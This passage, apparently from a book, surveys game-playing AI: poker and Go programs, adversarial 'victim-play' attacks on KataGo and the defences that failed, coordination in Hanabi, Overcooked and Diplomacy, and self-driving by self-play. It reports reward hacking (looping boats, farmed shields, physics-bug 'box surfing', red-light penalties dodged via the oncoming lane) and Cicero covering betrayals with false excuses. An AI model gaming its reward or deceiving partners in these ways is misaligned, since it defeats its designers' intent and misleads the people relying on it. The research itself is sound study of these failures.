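Without betting, the first player would win the $100 pot a quarter of the time, for an average of $25. Bigger bets do better because they allow more bluffs for each strong hand. The last column suggests why experts distrusted big bets. A badly chosen range of hands loses more money as the bet grows, and the players they saw going all in for no reason were losing money. The experts wrongly concluded that the bet itself was bad. In real games the opponent may hold the best hand, so very large bets suit situations where that is unlikely.

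Libratus arrived at its bets without studying human play. Its developers, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, computed its strategy by counterfactual regret minimisation, although Dharna and colleagues call it a neural-network program. The program plays against itself and, at each decision, keeps a running total, called regret, of how much better each alternative would have done than its current strategy. It then chooses among the actions with positive regret in proportion to that regret. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategy approaches an equilibrium, which no opponent can beat in the long run.

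The full game was too large to solve directly, so Libratus first solved a simplified version with fewer bet sizes and similar hands grouped together, then worked out the later rounds in more detail during play. The method compares each bet size with the others in the same situation, much as a rollout compares two backgammon moves. Libratus could always have made an ordinary bet, and often did, but it made huge bets where they had done better in its calculations.

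In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals and won about $1.77 million in chips, a margin that luck alone would very rarely produce. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, Brown recalls that Libratus would sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200, and that a professional holding the second-best possible hand might think for five minutes. Each evening, the organisers gave the professionals a record of every hand Libratus had held that day, although players normally see only about a third of an opponent's hands. The professionals still lost, so the bets cannot have worked through surprise alone. However, Libratus also filled gaps in its own strategy overnight.

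Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm built for six-player poker, also learned by minimising regret in self-play. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees against losing, so the evidence that Pluribus played soundly has to come from its results. Against five professionals at a time, it won about five big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per 100 hands over 10,000 hands, a high rate between strong players. "No human would ever bet like that," the players said, according to DW's *No human could do that* (2022).

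Pluribus also confirmed some of the professionals' habits. Most professionals avoid "limping", which means entering a hand by matching the big blind without raising. Pluribus limped early in training but stopped doing so in every position except the small blind. However, it often opened a round by betting after calling in the previous round, which many players considered a mistake.

### Positions with a proved answer

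In chess endgames with few pieces, a tablebase can remove any remaining doubt about whether a strange move is correct. An endgame tablebase lists every position that can arise with a few given pieces, along with the correct result for each. A computer builds it backwards, starting by marking every checkmate as lost for the mated player. It then marks a position as won for the player to move if any move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. It repeats these steps until it can mark no more positions, and the rest are draws.

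The procedure uses no estimates and assumes nothing about how the opponent will play. It has overturned expert opinion. For more than a century, players believed that a king and knight could hold out against a king and two bishops with a defence that the chess writers Kling and Horwitz published in 1851. In 1983 the computer scientist Ken Thompson calculated that the bishops usually win, though capturing the knight can take 66 moves.

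Perfect defence can also look wrong to a master. In the late 1970s Thompson challenged the American grandmaster Walter Browne to win with a queen against a rook, an ending that textbooks treated as routine. Browne could have won in 31 moves, but the computer kept avoiding the patterns he knew, and he failed to win within the 50 moves allowed. After two weeks of study he tried again and captured the rook on the 50th move. Some longer wins seem to teach players nothing. The chess writer Tim Krabbé examined a 262-move win with a rook and knight against two knights, and thought that a grandmaster would understand it no better than a beginner.

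A tablebase proof covers only the rules that the programmer included. In tournament chess, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Many early tablebases ignored this rule, so some of the wins they listed, including Krabbé's, would be draws under tournament rules. Later tablebases take the rule into account.

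## When is a winning strategy only an exploit?

A tablebase that ignores the 50-move rule plays perfectly, but under slightly different rules from tournament chess. Learning programs can also win without doing what their designers wanted, by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, the simulation or the opponent. Researchers can test whether a strategy depends on a particular flaw by correcting it and checking whether the strategy still works.

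### Points that did not measure success

OpenAI included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of racing games that measured how well its programs learned. Dharna and colleagues explain that researchers at the time usually used a game's own points as the reward. The boat that circled in the lagoon scored higher than the human players, and higher than any boat could by completing the course normally. More training would therefore not have fixed the problem, because circling was the better strategy for the reward OpenAI had set.

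Suppose each target is worth 10 points and a boat can hit 60 of them on its way to the finish, for 600 points. If three targets in a lagoon reappear every five seconds, circling there earns 6 points a second and overtakes racing after 100 seconds. The layout matters too. Dharna and colleagues think the boat would probably not have circled for ever if the course had no lagoon or the targets stood in slightly different places.

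DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward, which rewards intermediate steps to help a program learn a distant goal. Shaping rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based". In a potential-based reward, the designer gives each position a value Φ, such as the distance along the course, and rewards each move by Φ(new position) − Φ(old position). If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the values in between cancel and the boat's total is Φ(end) − Φ(start), which is zero if the boat circles back to where it began.

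Designers could avoid shaping by rewarding only the final result, but an untrained program may never reach it. In NetHack, a computer game in which players fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return to the surface, success is too rare for a program to learn from. Researchers usually reward the points earned in the game for killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring programs stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over, as one would expect from Goodhart's law.

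Mikayel Samvelyan and his co-workers had similar trouble with the war game StarCraft II. They set up small battles in which a separate learning program controlled each unit of an army, and they rewarded the programs for damaging an enemy's health or shield. But the shields of one race, the Protoss, recover over time. The programs learned to spare a Protoss enemy, wait for its shield to recover and damage it again. If an enemy has 100 points of health and 50 of shield, killing it immediately earns 150. Letting the shield recover fully three times before the kill, and destroying it each time, earns 300.

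The team patched this loophole. In other early experiments, they trained programs without shaping rewards, and Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, recalls that the rewards rose as hoped. When the team watched the battles, they saw the units running out of the area where the learning programs controlled them. Outside that area, StarCraft's built-in computer player took over and fought fairly well. This time the reward measured the right thing, since the army did win. The flaw was in the game environment, so the team kept the reward and changed the boundary to stop the built-in player from taking over.

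### Hide-and-seek with faulty physics

Bowen Baker and his colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with walls, ramps and blocks. The players could move objects and lock them in place. The hiders earned rewards for staying out of sight and the seekers for finding them. The hiders had some time to prepare before the seekers could move.

The first version of the playground had no edges, and the hiders always won by running backwards for ever while holding a wall between themselves and the seekers. The researchers changed both the world and the score to fix this, adding walls around the playground and a penalty for leaving it.

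The players then developed the kind of strategies the researchers had hoped for. Hiders wedged blocks into doorways and locked them. Seekers used ramps to climb over the walls. But each side also learned to use faults in the physics engine, the software that calculates how objects move and collide. Hiders could force a ramp through the outer wall, out of the seekers' reach, by pushing it into a corner of the playground at just the right angle. Seekers took a box to a ramp that the hiders had locked, climbed from the ramp onto the box and rode it to the hiders' shelter. This "box surfing" worked because the simulator let players apply a force to themselves even when they weren't standing on the ground.

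These tricks need different fixes than running away does. A better collision calculation would keep the ramps inside, and a rule that players can push off only from the floor would stop the surfing. Neither fix would change the scoring, which correctly recorded who had found whom.

### Why wedging a door looks clever and surfing looks like cheating

Wedging a door and surfing on a box both raised the reward within the simulator's rules, and nobody had programmed either strategy. One difference is whether they would work in the real world. Wedging a door with a heavy object would work in a real house, so by this test it is a discovery about blocks and doorways. Surfing is a discovery only about the software, because a person standing on a real box has nothing outside it to push against.

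Realism doesn't explain every verdict, though. Real blocks don't lock at a touch, yet nobody objects to the hiders' locking them, because the researchers gave them that ability on purpose. People can run away from a real game of hide-and-seek, but they stay because everyone understands that the game has a boundary, even if nobody has said where it is. The agents could run away because the game lacked a constraint, whereas surfing and the vanishing ramps came from faults in the simulator.

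The researchers' purpose explains the verdicts better. Dharna and colleagues say they wanted creative strategies that a person might try and that didn't depend on faulty physics. A team looking for bugs in the physics engine would have preferred the surfing.

Sometimes researchers can compare a flawed simulation with the game it imitates. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate the video game Doom, then trained a player entirely inside the imitation. In early experiments, the player learned to move in ways that kept the monsters from shooting fireballs, and could make a fireball vanish as it formed. No such move exists in Doom, and Ha and Schmidhuber warn that such a strategy will fail in the actual game.

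### Training a program to beat one opponent

A program can also win by exploiting a weakness in its opponent, even when the game works as intended and the program follows the rules. Human players often do this, and people don't call it cheating when a chess player studies a rival's bad habits. But such a win may be very weak evidence of how well the winner plays.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for an exploitable weakness in KataGo. They adapted self-play into "victim-play", in which an attacker trained against a fixed copy of KataGo, the victim. The attacker started from a random network and learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo without copying it. When it searched ahead, it used its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies, so it could plan for KataGo's likely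 moves, including bad ones. The team needed to run KataGo's network on any position, but did not need to see inside it.

An attacker that starts out playing randomly would lose almost every game to KataGo at full strength, so Wang's team first trained it against old, weak versions of the network. They moved to a stronger version whenever the attacker was winning often enough. Once the attacker could beat the latest version, they gradually let KataGo search more before each move.

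The first successful attack depended on how computers score Go. A game ends when both players pass. People then normally agree to remove stones that could not have avoided capture, but the rules KataGo was using count every stone still on the board. The attacker secured one corner and left some hopeless stones in KataGo's much larger area. KataGo passed too early, the attacker passed as well, and the hopeless stones stopped KataGo from scoring that area. Playing without search, KataGo lost 99.9 per cent of these games. The attacker's training had used 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo's.

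KataGo had trained under these rules, but one could still call this a flaw in the rules rather than in KataGo. To remove that doubt, Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. When the team repeated the training against the protected KataGo, it produced a completely different attack.

### The ring that KataGo misjudged

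In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group around some of the attacker's stones. The attacker then surrounded the ring from outside and captured all of it, which decided the game. For most of the game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

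More search helped KataGo, but not enough. In the table, a visit is one simulated continuation in KataGo's search. Wang's team estimate that this version of KataGo plays better than any human at more than about 128 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

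With only 50 games, the last figure could easily be ten percentage points too high or too low, but even at the lower value the attacker would still win more than half its games. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The attacker used only 600 visits, and giving it more brought no improvement. Search probably helps KataGo so little because each line of play ends in an evaluation by the network. If the network wrongly rates the ring as safe, thousands of lines will repeat that error until the search looks far enough ahead to reach the capture.

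The attacker plays Go so badly that it loses to amateurs, who lose to professionals, who lose to KataGo, which loses to the attacker. Game theorists call such a relationship non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. Some researchers had expected these cycles to become rarer among very strong players, and an idealised form of self-play does lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But KataGo trained against copies of itself, which presumably rarely built or attacked such rings of stones.

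Both sides of these games look alien. To a spectator, the attacker's moves are close to nonsense, and KataGo misses a danger that an amateur can see. The ring attack fails against an ordinary club player, whereas later and stronger programs still rate a move like AlphaGo's 37th against Lee Sedol highly. The attack is therefore an exploit as a way to play Go, but it is also a real discovery about KataGo, because enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019 without, as far as Wang and colleagues know, ever exploiting the weakness.

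Wang's team also tried the attack on other programs. Without further training, their attacker won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against another strong program, ELF OpenGo. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then played the strategy himself, without help from a computer. On a public Go server he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot unaffiliated with the team. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the method against several leading programs.

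Pelrine's success shows that the attack does not depend on a memorised series of moves. He understood the idea behind it and could adapt when an opponent replied differently, whereas the trained attacker modelled every opponent's replies as KataGo's.

### Three defences and the attacks that broke them

The obvious repair is to train KataGo on ring attacks, and in December 2022 its developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions where one was already under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning against networks that used even a little search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo. The retrained attacker won 47 per cent of 400 games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring, and 17.5 per cent of 40 games at 100,000 visits.

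*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later KataGo networks, which had more than twice as much of this training, and two other defences. One defence alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In each round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself.

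For the other defence, Tseng's team used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points and needs many layers to relate distant parts of the board. KataGo's main developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, which might fail on large groups. Tseng's team built a Go program around a transformer, which can relate any two points directly. With enough search it reached roughly the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

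All three defences failed against attackers that the team trained specifically to beat them.

| Defence | Successful attack | Defender's visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | Two-stone "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 network | Larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring round a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
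| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring with many stones open to capture | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer network | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" is the only attack in the table that doesn't involve a ring. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and then needs to capture one back. The rules forbid that recapture because it would repeat an earlier position, so a group of the attacker's that had seemed dead survives. The mistake is odd because KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network's input marks the moves the rule forbids.

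The defences did make attacks harder. The long ring that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096. After nine rounds, KataGo also beat almost every earlier attacker as long as it could search a little. But it had not learned the general idea, and needed new training for each variation. Tseng and colleagues say that people barely notice the differences between rings and find them all about equally easy to handle, and that anyone who understands the attack can readily teach a novice to resist it.

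The attacker that won 81 per cent of its games had also needed less than 5 per cent of the computation that went into the defended network. Defending against an attack that KataGo had already met took little computation, however, and in the nine-round experiment the team used 18 times as much computation to find attacks as to learn to resist them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that a large enough collection of attacks might still produce a full defence, if researchers could find them faster.

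Since the transformer also failed, they suspect self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that reason exactly as it does. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, provide some evidence that self-play is not the whole explanation. They trained two networks, one convolutional and the other a mix of convolutional and transformer layers, on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. On 24 recorded games from the ring attack, their measure of how likely the attack was to succeed was 70 per cent for the convolutional network and 24 per cent for the mixed one. The convolutional network was therefore still very vulnerable, although it had learned only from human games. Perhaps large rings are too rare in both self-play and human games for a network to learn about them.

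The mixed network's result is promising, but recorded games are an easy test because the attacker in them cannot adapt. KataGo's developers had already stopped one fixed attacker, but a retrained one then succeeded. Showing that the mixed network is safe would require training a new attacker against it.

### Shin Jin-seo's two wins

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won his handicap match against KataGo in Seoul in July 2026. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, describes this as the first win by a professional against KataGo in an official game. Pelrine and others had beaten KataGo years earlier with the ring attack, though PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first human to defeat it.

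*韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 (2026), puts the value of Shin's two-stone handicap at about 17 points. Shin also had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. According to *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026), he still lost the first game heavily after an early move he had not expected.

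For the second game Shin chose an opening with a long standard sequence that filled much of the board early, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. KataGo recovered in the middle of the game, and Shin said afterwards that at one point he thought he was losing, but he won by 4.5 points. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (观察者网, 2026) reports that in the third game he again avoided complicated fights and concentrated on secure territory. He attacked at move 80, used the resulting strength to gain more territory and won by 11.5 points.

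The margins suggest KataGo was still the stronger player. Shin began the third game with an estimated lead of 18.5 points and gave back about 7, and in the second game he gave back 12 or more. Some of that may have been deliberate, because a player who is ahead can sensibly give up a few points to keep the position simple, but a player of equal strength would not have needed the two stones.

The reports of Shin's wins don't describe anything like the ring attack. His plan took account of KataGo's strength in fighting, but it relied on playing accurately and protecting a lead, which would help against any stronger opponent. His wins were impressive for that reason, and because KataGo had overwhelmed earlier professionals who received the same handicap. Pelrine won after giving KataGo nine stones, while Shin, the best player in the world, needed two stones from it, so the handicaps alone would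 give a very misleading picture of the two men's skill.

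## What happens when the machine must play with people?

Shin Jin-seo could use any plan that worked against KataGo, even one that KataGo's search had not included. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs have less freedom, because each has to do what the other expects. They need a convention, which is one of several equally good ways to coordinate and works only if everyone follows it. A program that trains with copies of itself will usually settle on some convention, but nothing in the training favours the one that people use.

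### Why two-player contests are safer

Libratus could rely on self-play because two-player poker is a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Let v be the first player's average result when both sides play as well as possible. An equilibrium strategy for the first player earns at least v on average against any opponent, and an equilibrium strategy for the second player limits the first to at most v on average. So the average result is v even if the two players have learned different equilibria.

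An opponent's mistake never lowers the program's score below v and often helps the program, but a partner's mistake can hurt it badly. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares two tiny games. In the competitive one, the program picks the move that earns 3 points against the best reply, and gets 7 if the person blunders. In the cooperative one, it picks the move that earns both players 8 points if its partner replies correctly, but if the partner gets it wrong, both receive 1, the worst result in the game.

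Play with a human partner can fail even when the partner makes no mistake. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each can swerve to their own left or right. They score 1 if both choose left or both choose right, and 0 if they crash. Let p be the probability that a program in training goes left. When it plays with a copy of itself, going left scores p on average and going right scores 1 − p. If p starts at 0.51, left does slightly better, so training raises p, which makes left better still, until the program always goes left. If p starts at 0.49, it ends up always going right.

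Both programs finish training with a perfect score, so more training would change nothing. Yet a program that goes left will crash every time it is paired with one that goes right. If half of all training runs produce each kind of program, two separately trained programs will score 0.5 on average. If a task involves ten independent choices of this kind, the chance that two programs agree on all ten is 1 in 1,024.

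### Secret codes in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. The cards come in five colours and are numbered from 1 to 5. The team must lay out each colour in order, for a maximum of 25 points, and loses after three mistakes. A hint tells a partner which of their cards have a certain colour or number. Hints are scarce, so good players give them extra meanings, and a program can invent meanings that nobody else would guess.

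Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured how poorly such meanings work with new partners. "Zero-shot" means that the partners have never played together and have no time to adapt. The team trained 12 programs by each of four methods, varying the network design and random starting point, and paired every program with the others trained by the same method.

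| Training method | Average score with itself | Average score with a separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play plus card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-Play plus card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

In one pair trained by ordinary self-play, the first program hinted at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took this to mean "play your second card".

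Other-Play prevents many of these codes by using the game's symmetries, which are changes of label that don't affect play, such as swapping red and blue throughout a Hanabi pack. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) counts 120 ways of rearranging the five colours. Other-Play gives each program its own random rearrangement before every training game, so one player's red may be the other's green. A rule such as "red means play your newest card" then works only by luck, so the programs learn not to use it.

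Hu and colleagues illustrate the result with ten levers. Two strangers each choose a lever and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, which scores 1 with a copy but only about 0.11 on average with a separately trained partner. Other-Play shuffles the nine identical levers, so the program learns to choose the tenth, the only one that both players can tell apart from the rest. This method would not help on the narrow road, because neither side stands out, so a newcomer has to find out what other drivers do.

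Card prediction, an extra task in which the program learns to tell which cards are playable, helped about as much as Other-Play did. Other-Play also failed to remove some secret codes. One program trained with it used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a code that still works however the colours are rearranged. Other-Play also requires designers to know the symmetries in advance. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) extends the method to symmetries that a program learns. Cui, Hu and colleagues avoid using symmetries in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) by training a series of programs, each of which learns to play with the previous one.

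To test Other-Play with people, Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board-game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with the best Other-Play program and one with a leading self-play program. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play program and 9.15 with the self-play program. Three mistakes ended 45 per cent of the Other-Play games and 85 per cent of the self-play games. The self-play program had averaged 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in their random starting point, so its score with them was a poor guide to its score with people. Other-Play clearly improved on self-play, but an older, hand-written program had averaged about 15 with human partners.

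### Cooking with a stranger

Carroll and colleagues ran a larger test with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it on a plate and serve it, which earns the team 20 points. The researchers recorded people playing 12 to 17 games in each of five kitchens and trained a network to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning to train a program with this imitator as its partner.

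Sixty people each played in all five kitchens with one kind of program, trained on the imitator, by self-play, or in a population of other programs. The imitator-trained program scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Over all five kitchens, its advantage was statistically significant against both self-play (p = 0.01) and population training (p < 0.01).

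The self-play programs had narrow habits. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one, and stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually played as if everyone would go round in the same direction, and kept bumping into people until they gave way. The gap between the programs was smaller with people than with a simulated human partner, probably because people learned to work around the programs' habits.

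The imitator may have helped only because it was unpredictable, not because it resembled a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but later results suggest that varied partners can replace human data in this game. The program in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) trained with a pool of self-play partners that included early, unskilled versions. People played 20 rounds and stated a preference after every two. They scored higher with this program than with one trained on an imitator, and preferred it. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), a program trained to handle different conventions did better in the ring-shaped kitchen than an expert human partner, though the evidence was fairly weak (p = 0.045).

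Training with a varied pool of partners did not prepare a program for a person who wanted something other than the most points. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen that also has tomatoes. A player who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, and a program trained with the pool method adds onions, which makes the soup worthless. Its training partners had followed various conventions for making onion soup, but none had preferred tomatoes.

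### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and anyone who controls 18 wins. Players need allies, although only one of them can win. In the "no-press" version they cannot talk, and everyone reveals their orders simultaneously. One player's unit can support another's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly, so allies who choose different targets waste their turn. As in six-player poker, playing an equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee a good result, and in Diplomacy the other six players may be following a different equilibrium.

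Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained the program DORA without using data from human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA averaged 78 per cent against top players, after a correction for luck. It was still far from an equilibrium, since a program trained to exploit it won 86 per cent of their games.

The seven-player results were very different. In a draw, each player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of all the players' squares, so seven equal players would average 14.3 per cent. One DORA among six copies of SearchBot, a program built from human games, scored 11 per cent. One SearchBot among six DORAs scored only 1.1 per cent, so DORA was not simply weak. When the researchers trained a second DORA from a different random start, each version scored between 3 and 8 per cent among six copies of the other.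 Neither version had human habits, so these cannot explain the low scores.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the researchers' next program, Diplodocus, which combined self-play with a KL penalty for departing from human play. To plan a turn, the program lists up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player and simulates the turn many times, gradually favouring the orders that do well. For every player, it draws the strength of the penalty, λ, at random from values between 0.0001 and 0.1, to represent people who stick to human habits more or less closely. Diplodocus then chooses its own orders with λ at 0.0001, so it plans for fairly human opponents while playing much more freely itself. On the first turn it uses 0.01, which keeps its openings closer to human ones.

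Two versions of Diplodocus, one trained with a stronger penalty than the other, played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had six people and one program, and nobody knew which player was the program. Another program in the tournament, BRBot, had learned the best response to a network that imitated people.

| Program | Average score | Rank among the 43 entrants with at least five games |
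|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, stronger penalty | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus, weaker penalty | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

Both versions of Diplodocus did much better than DORA, but with 50 games each and standard errors of three or four percentage points, the results do not show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, or even than BRBot. Three experts reviewed games without knowing which program had played. One noticed that DORA did not seem to allow for vindictiveness, and repeatedly played as if a hostile neighbour would not attack.

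### Germany goes to sea

Diplodocus still played unconventionally despite the penalty. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on a later program, described Diplodocus's strangest strategies to Dharna and colleagues. When playing as Germany, which normally relies on armies, it built mainly fleets and attacked Scandinavia. Fleets are little use for defending Germany, so the plan depended on France leaving the weak western border alone. Most French players did, because they did not see a naval Germany as a threat.

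In another game, Diplodocus played England and abandoned the whole country. Players can build new units only in their home centres, so it could no longer replace its losses. It later recaptured England and finished in a very strong position.

Zijlstra adopted part of this approach. When he is under attack, he now pushes into safe areas such as Scandinavia and Iberia instead of concentrating on his home centres, and for a long time this helped him match the program's results in one tournament. He suspects that playing its full German opening would improve his average, but he doesn't play it because he finds it "uncomfortably committal" and hates the idea of throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in.

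The scoring system encourages such gambles. Suppose a player can safely hold 5 of the 34 centres while six rivals share the rest equally. That scores about 15 per cent. A gamble with equal chances of ending with 10 centres or none also averages 5 centres, but it scores about 51 per cent half the time, for an average of over 25 per cent. Diplodocus was trained to raise its average score, with no reward for consistency. Zijlstra values consistency, so he can reasonably turn down a strategy that is sound by the program's objective.

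One of the three reviewers, however, called the version with the weaker penalty "very weak" and complained that it abandoned its own position for adventures that usually failed, including one that left England's forces in Portugal. The other two thought it very strong. Each reviewer saw different games, which may explain some of the disagreement. Zijlstra's examples can't settle it because they are all successes.

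Diplodocus could also use human conventions against people. Playing Italy in one game, it entered one of Zijlstra's home centres, then repeatedly supported his units in ways that served only to signal friendship. After he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, it attacked him.

Cicero, which Zijlstra helped to develop, plays the full game, in which players negotiate in ordinary language. Its developers made its messages match its planned moves, because players who lie too often lose their allies' trust. A separate filter blocked messages that would harm its position. If Cicero planned to betray someone, an honest message would reveal the plan, so it sent nothing. Afterwards it often apologised and said it had not seen the other player's message in time. People usually accepted this excuse the first time. The rule against lying covered only Cicero's planned moves, so neither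 its silence nor a false excuse about the past broke it.

### Racing etiquette as a list of penalties

Designers can also write human norms into the objective. Peter Wurman and his colleagues at Sony AI trained Gran Turismo Sophy to race against people in a driving game. Racing drivers must leave each other room and avoid causing crashes, but human stewards often decide who was at fault, and no formula fully captures their judgement.

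Sophy's main reward was for progress along the track. It also earned a bonus for gaining on nearby cars, and lost it if they gained ground on Sophy. It was penalised for leaving the track, hitting walls and letting the tyres slide. Three more penalties covered contact with other cars. The first applied to any collision, whoever caused it; the second to running into a car from behind; and the third to collisions that its developers classed as unsporting. A penalty that ignores blame is easy to compute, but if it is too large, the car will give way to anyone who drives at it. In October 2021, a team of four Sophy cars beat four leading human players by 104 points to 52.

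### Do self-driving cars need human examples?

Ordinary traffic depends on more conventions than racing does, and a mistake can kill someone. In 2025, Marco Cusumano-Towner and his colleagues at Apple published Gigaflow, a system that learned to drive through self-play without human driving data. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports that Gigaflow averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in a long simulation where every car used the same program. Gigaflow also matched recorded human drivers on its developers' own combined score for safety and progress.

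Gigaflow's polite driving came from its reward terms as well as from self-play. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, count nine reward terms that its designers had to tune. Sisask and colleagues used similar terms, several of them traffic rules, when they tried to reproduce the system on a map of Tartu, in Estonia. They rewarded cars for reaching points on their route, keeping to the centre of a lane, facing the right way and keeping moving, and penalised them for collisions, harsh acceleration and crossing a red light.

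The Tartu team then tested which other rules the program had learned. In 128 tests where a car started in the wrong lane for its turn, it failed only once to change lanes in time. In another 63 tests, two cars approached a junction or roundabout, one on the main road and the other behind a give-way line. They never collided, but in 59 per cent of the tests the car on the main road gave way. When the researchers hid the lines from the program, its behaviour changed in only one test. The program had learned to make the cars avoid each other but not which car had priority, which would confuse a human driver who expected to go first.

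Some of the program's cars also avoided the penalty for running red lights by driving in the oncoming lane, because the simulator represented each light as a line across only the lane entering the junction. This accounted for about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected. Most of the others happened because the test used a different definition of a violation. Gigaflow rarely ran red lights, although its designers seem to have modelled them in much the same way, so this way of modelling lights doesn't always lead to the behaviour. The Tartu programs were about a tenth of Gigaflow's size.

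Cornelisse and colleagues tested the effect of human data more directly. Their program gained 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road, with no other reward. They trained some versions by self-play alone and gave others a KL penalty based on recordings of human driving. This penalty reverses the order of the two policies in the formula for the KL-regularised objective, so it is largest when a program rarely does what people commonly do. Each version then drove one car through 10,000 recorded traffic scenes while the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements.

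Self-play alone caused a collision in 2.1 per cent of scenes. Adding thirty minutes of human data reduced this to 0.7 per cent, and three hours reduced it to 0.6 per cent. A program that mainly imitated people, using 52 days of recordings, caused a collision in 1.6 per cent. Human data also made collisions less severe. In the self-play program's collisions, 23 per cent involved a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2 per cent for a version with human data. The self-play cars had been rushing, finishing in 38 time steps on average, while the cars with human data took 64.

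However, cars trained with 30 minutes of human data left the road more often, in 1.4 per cent of scenes compared with 0.6 per cent under self-play alone. The self-play version also had some human influence, because the starting positions and destinations came from real traffic. The recorded vehicles could not brake or swerve in response, as live drivers would. In the 200 hardest scenes, the programs trained with human data still caused collisions 2.1 to 2.8 per cent of the time.

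Simulated cars can therefore avoid each other without human recordings, and Gigaflow's results suggest that carefully tuned rewards can achieve much more than that. Cornelisse and colleagues did not test their program against Gigaflow, so the two studies don't show which approach produces more humanlike driving. But some norms are much easier to record than to define. For example, Sisask and colleagues, who hope to put their program on real roads in Tartu, have yet to find a general rule for deciding whether a car has given way at a line.

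## Why do optimised bodies move so strangely?

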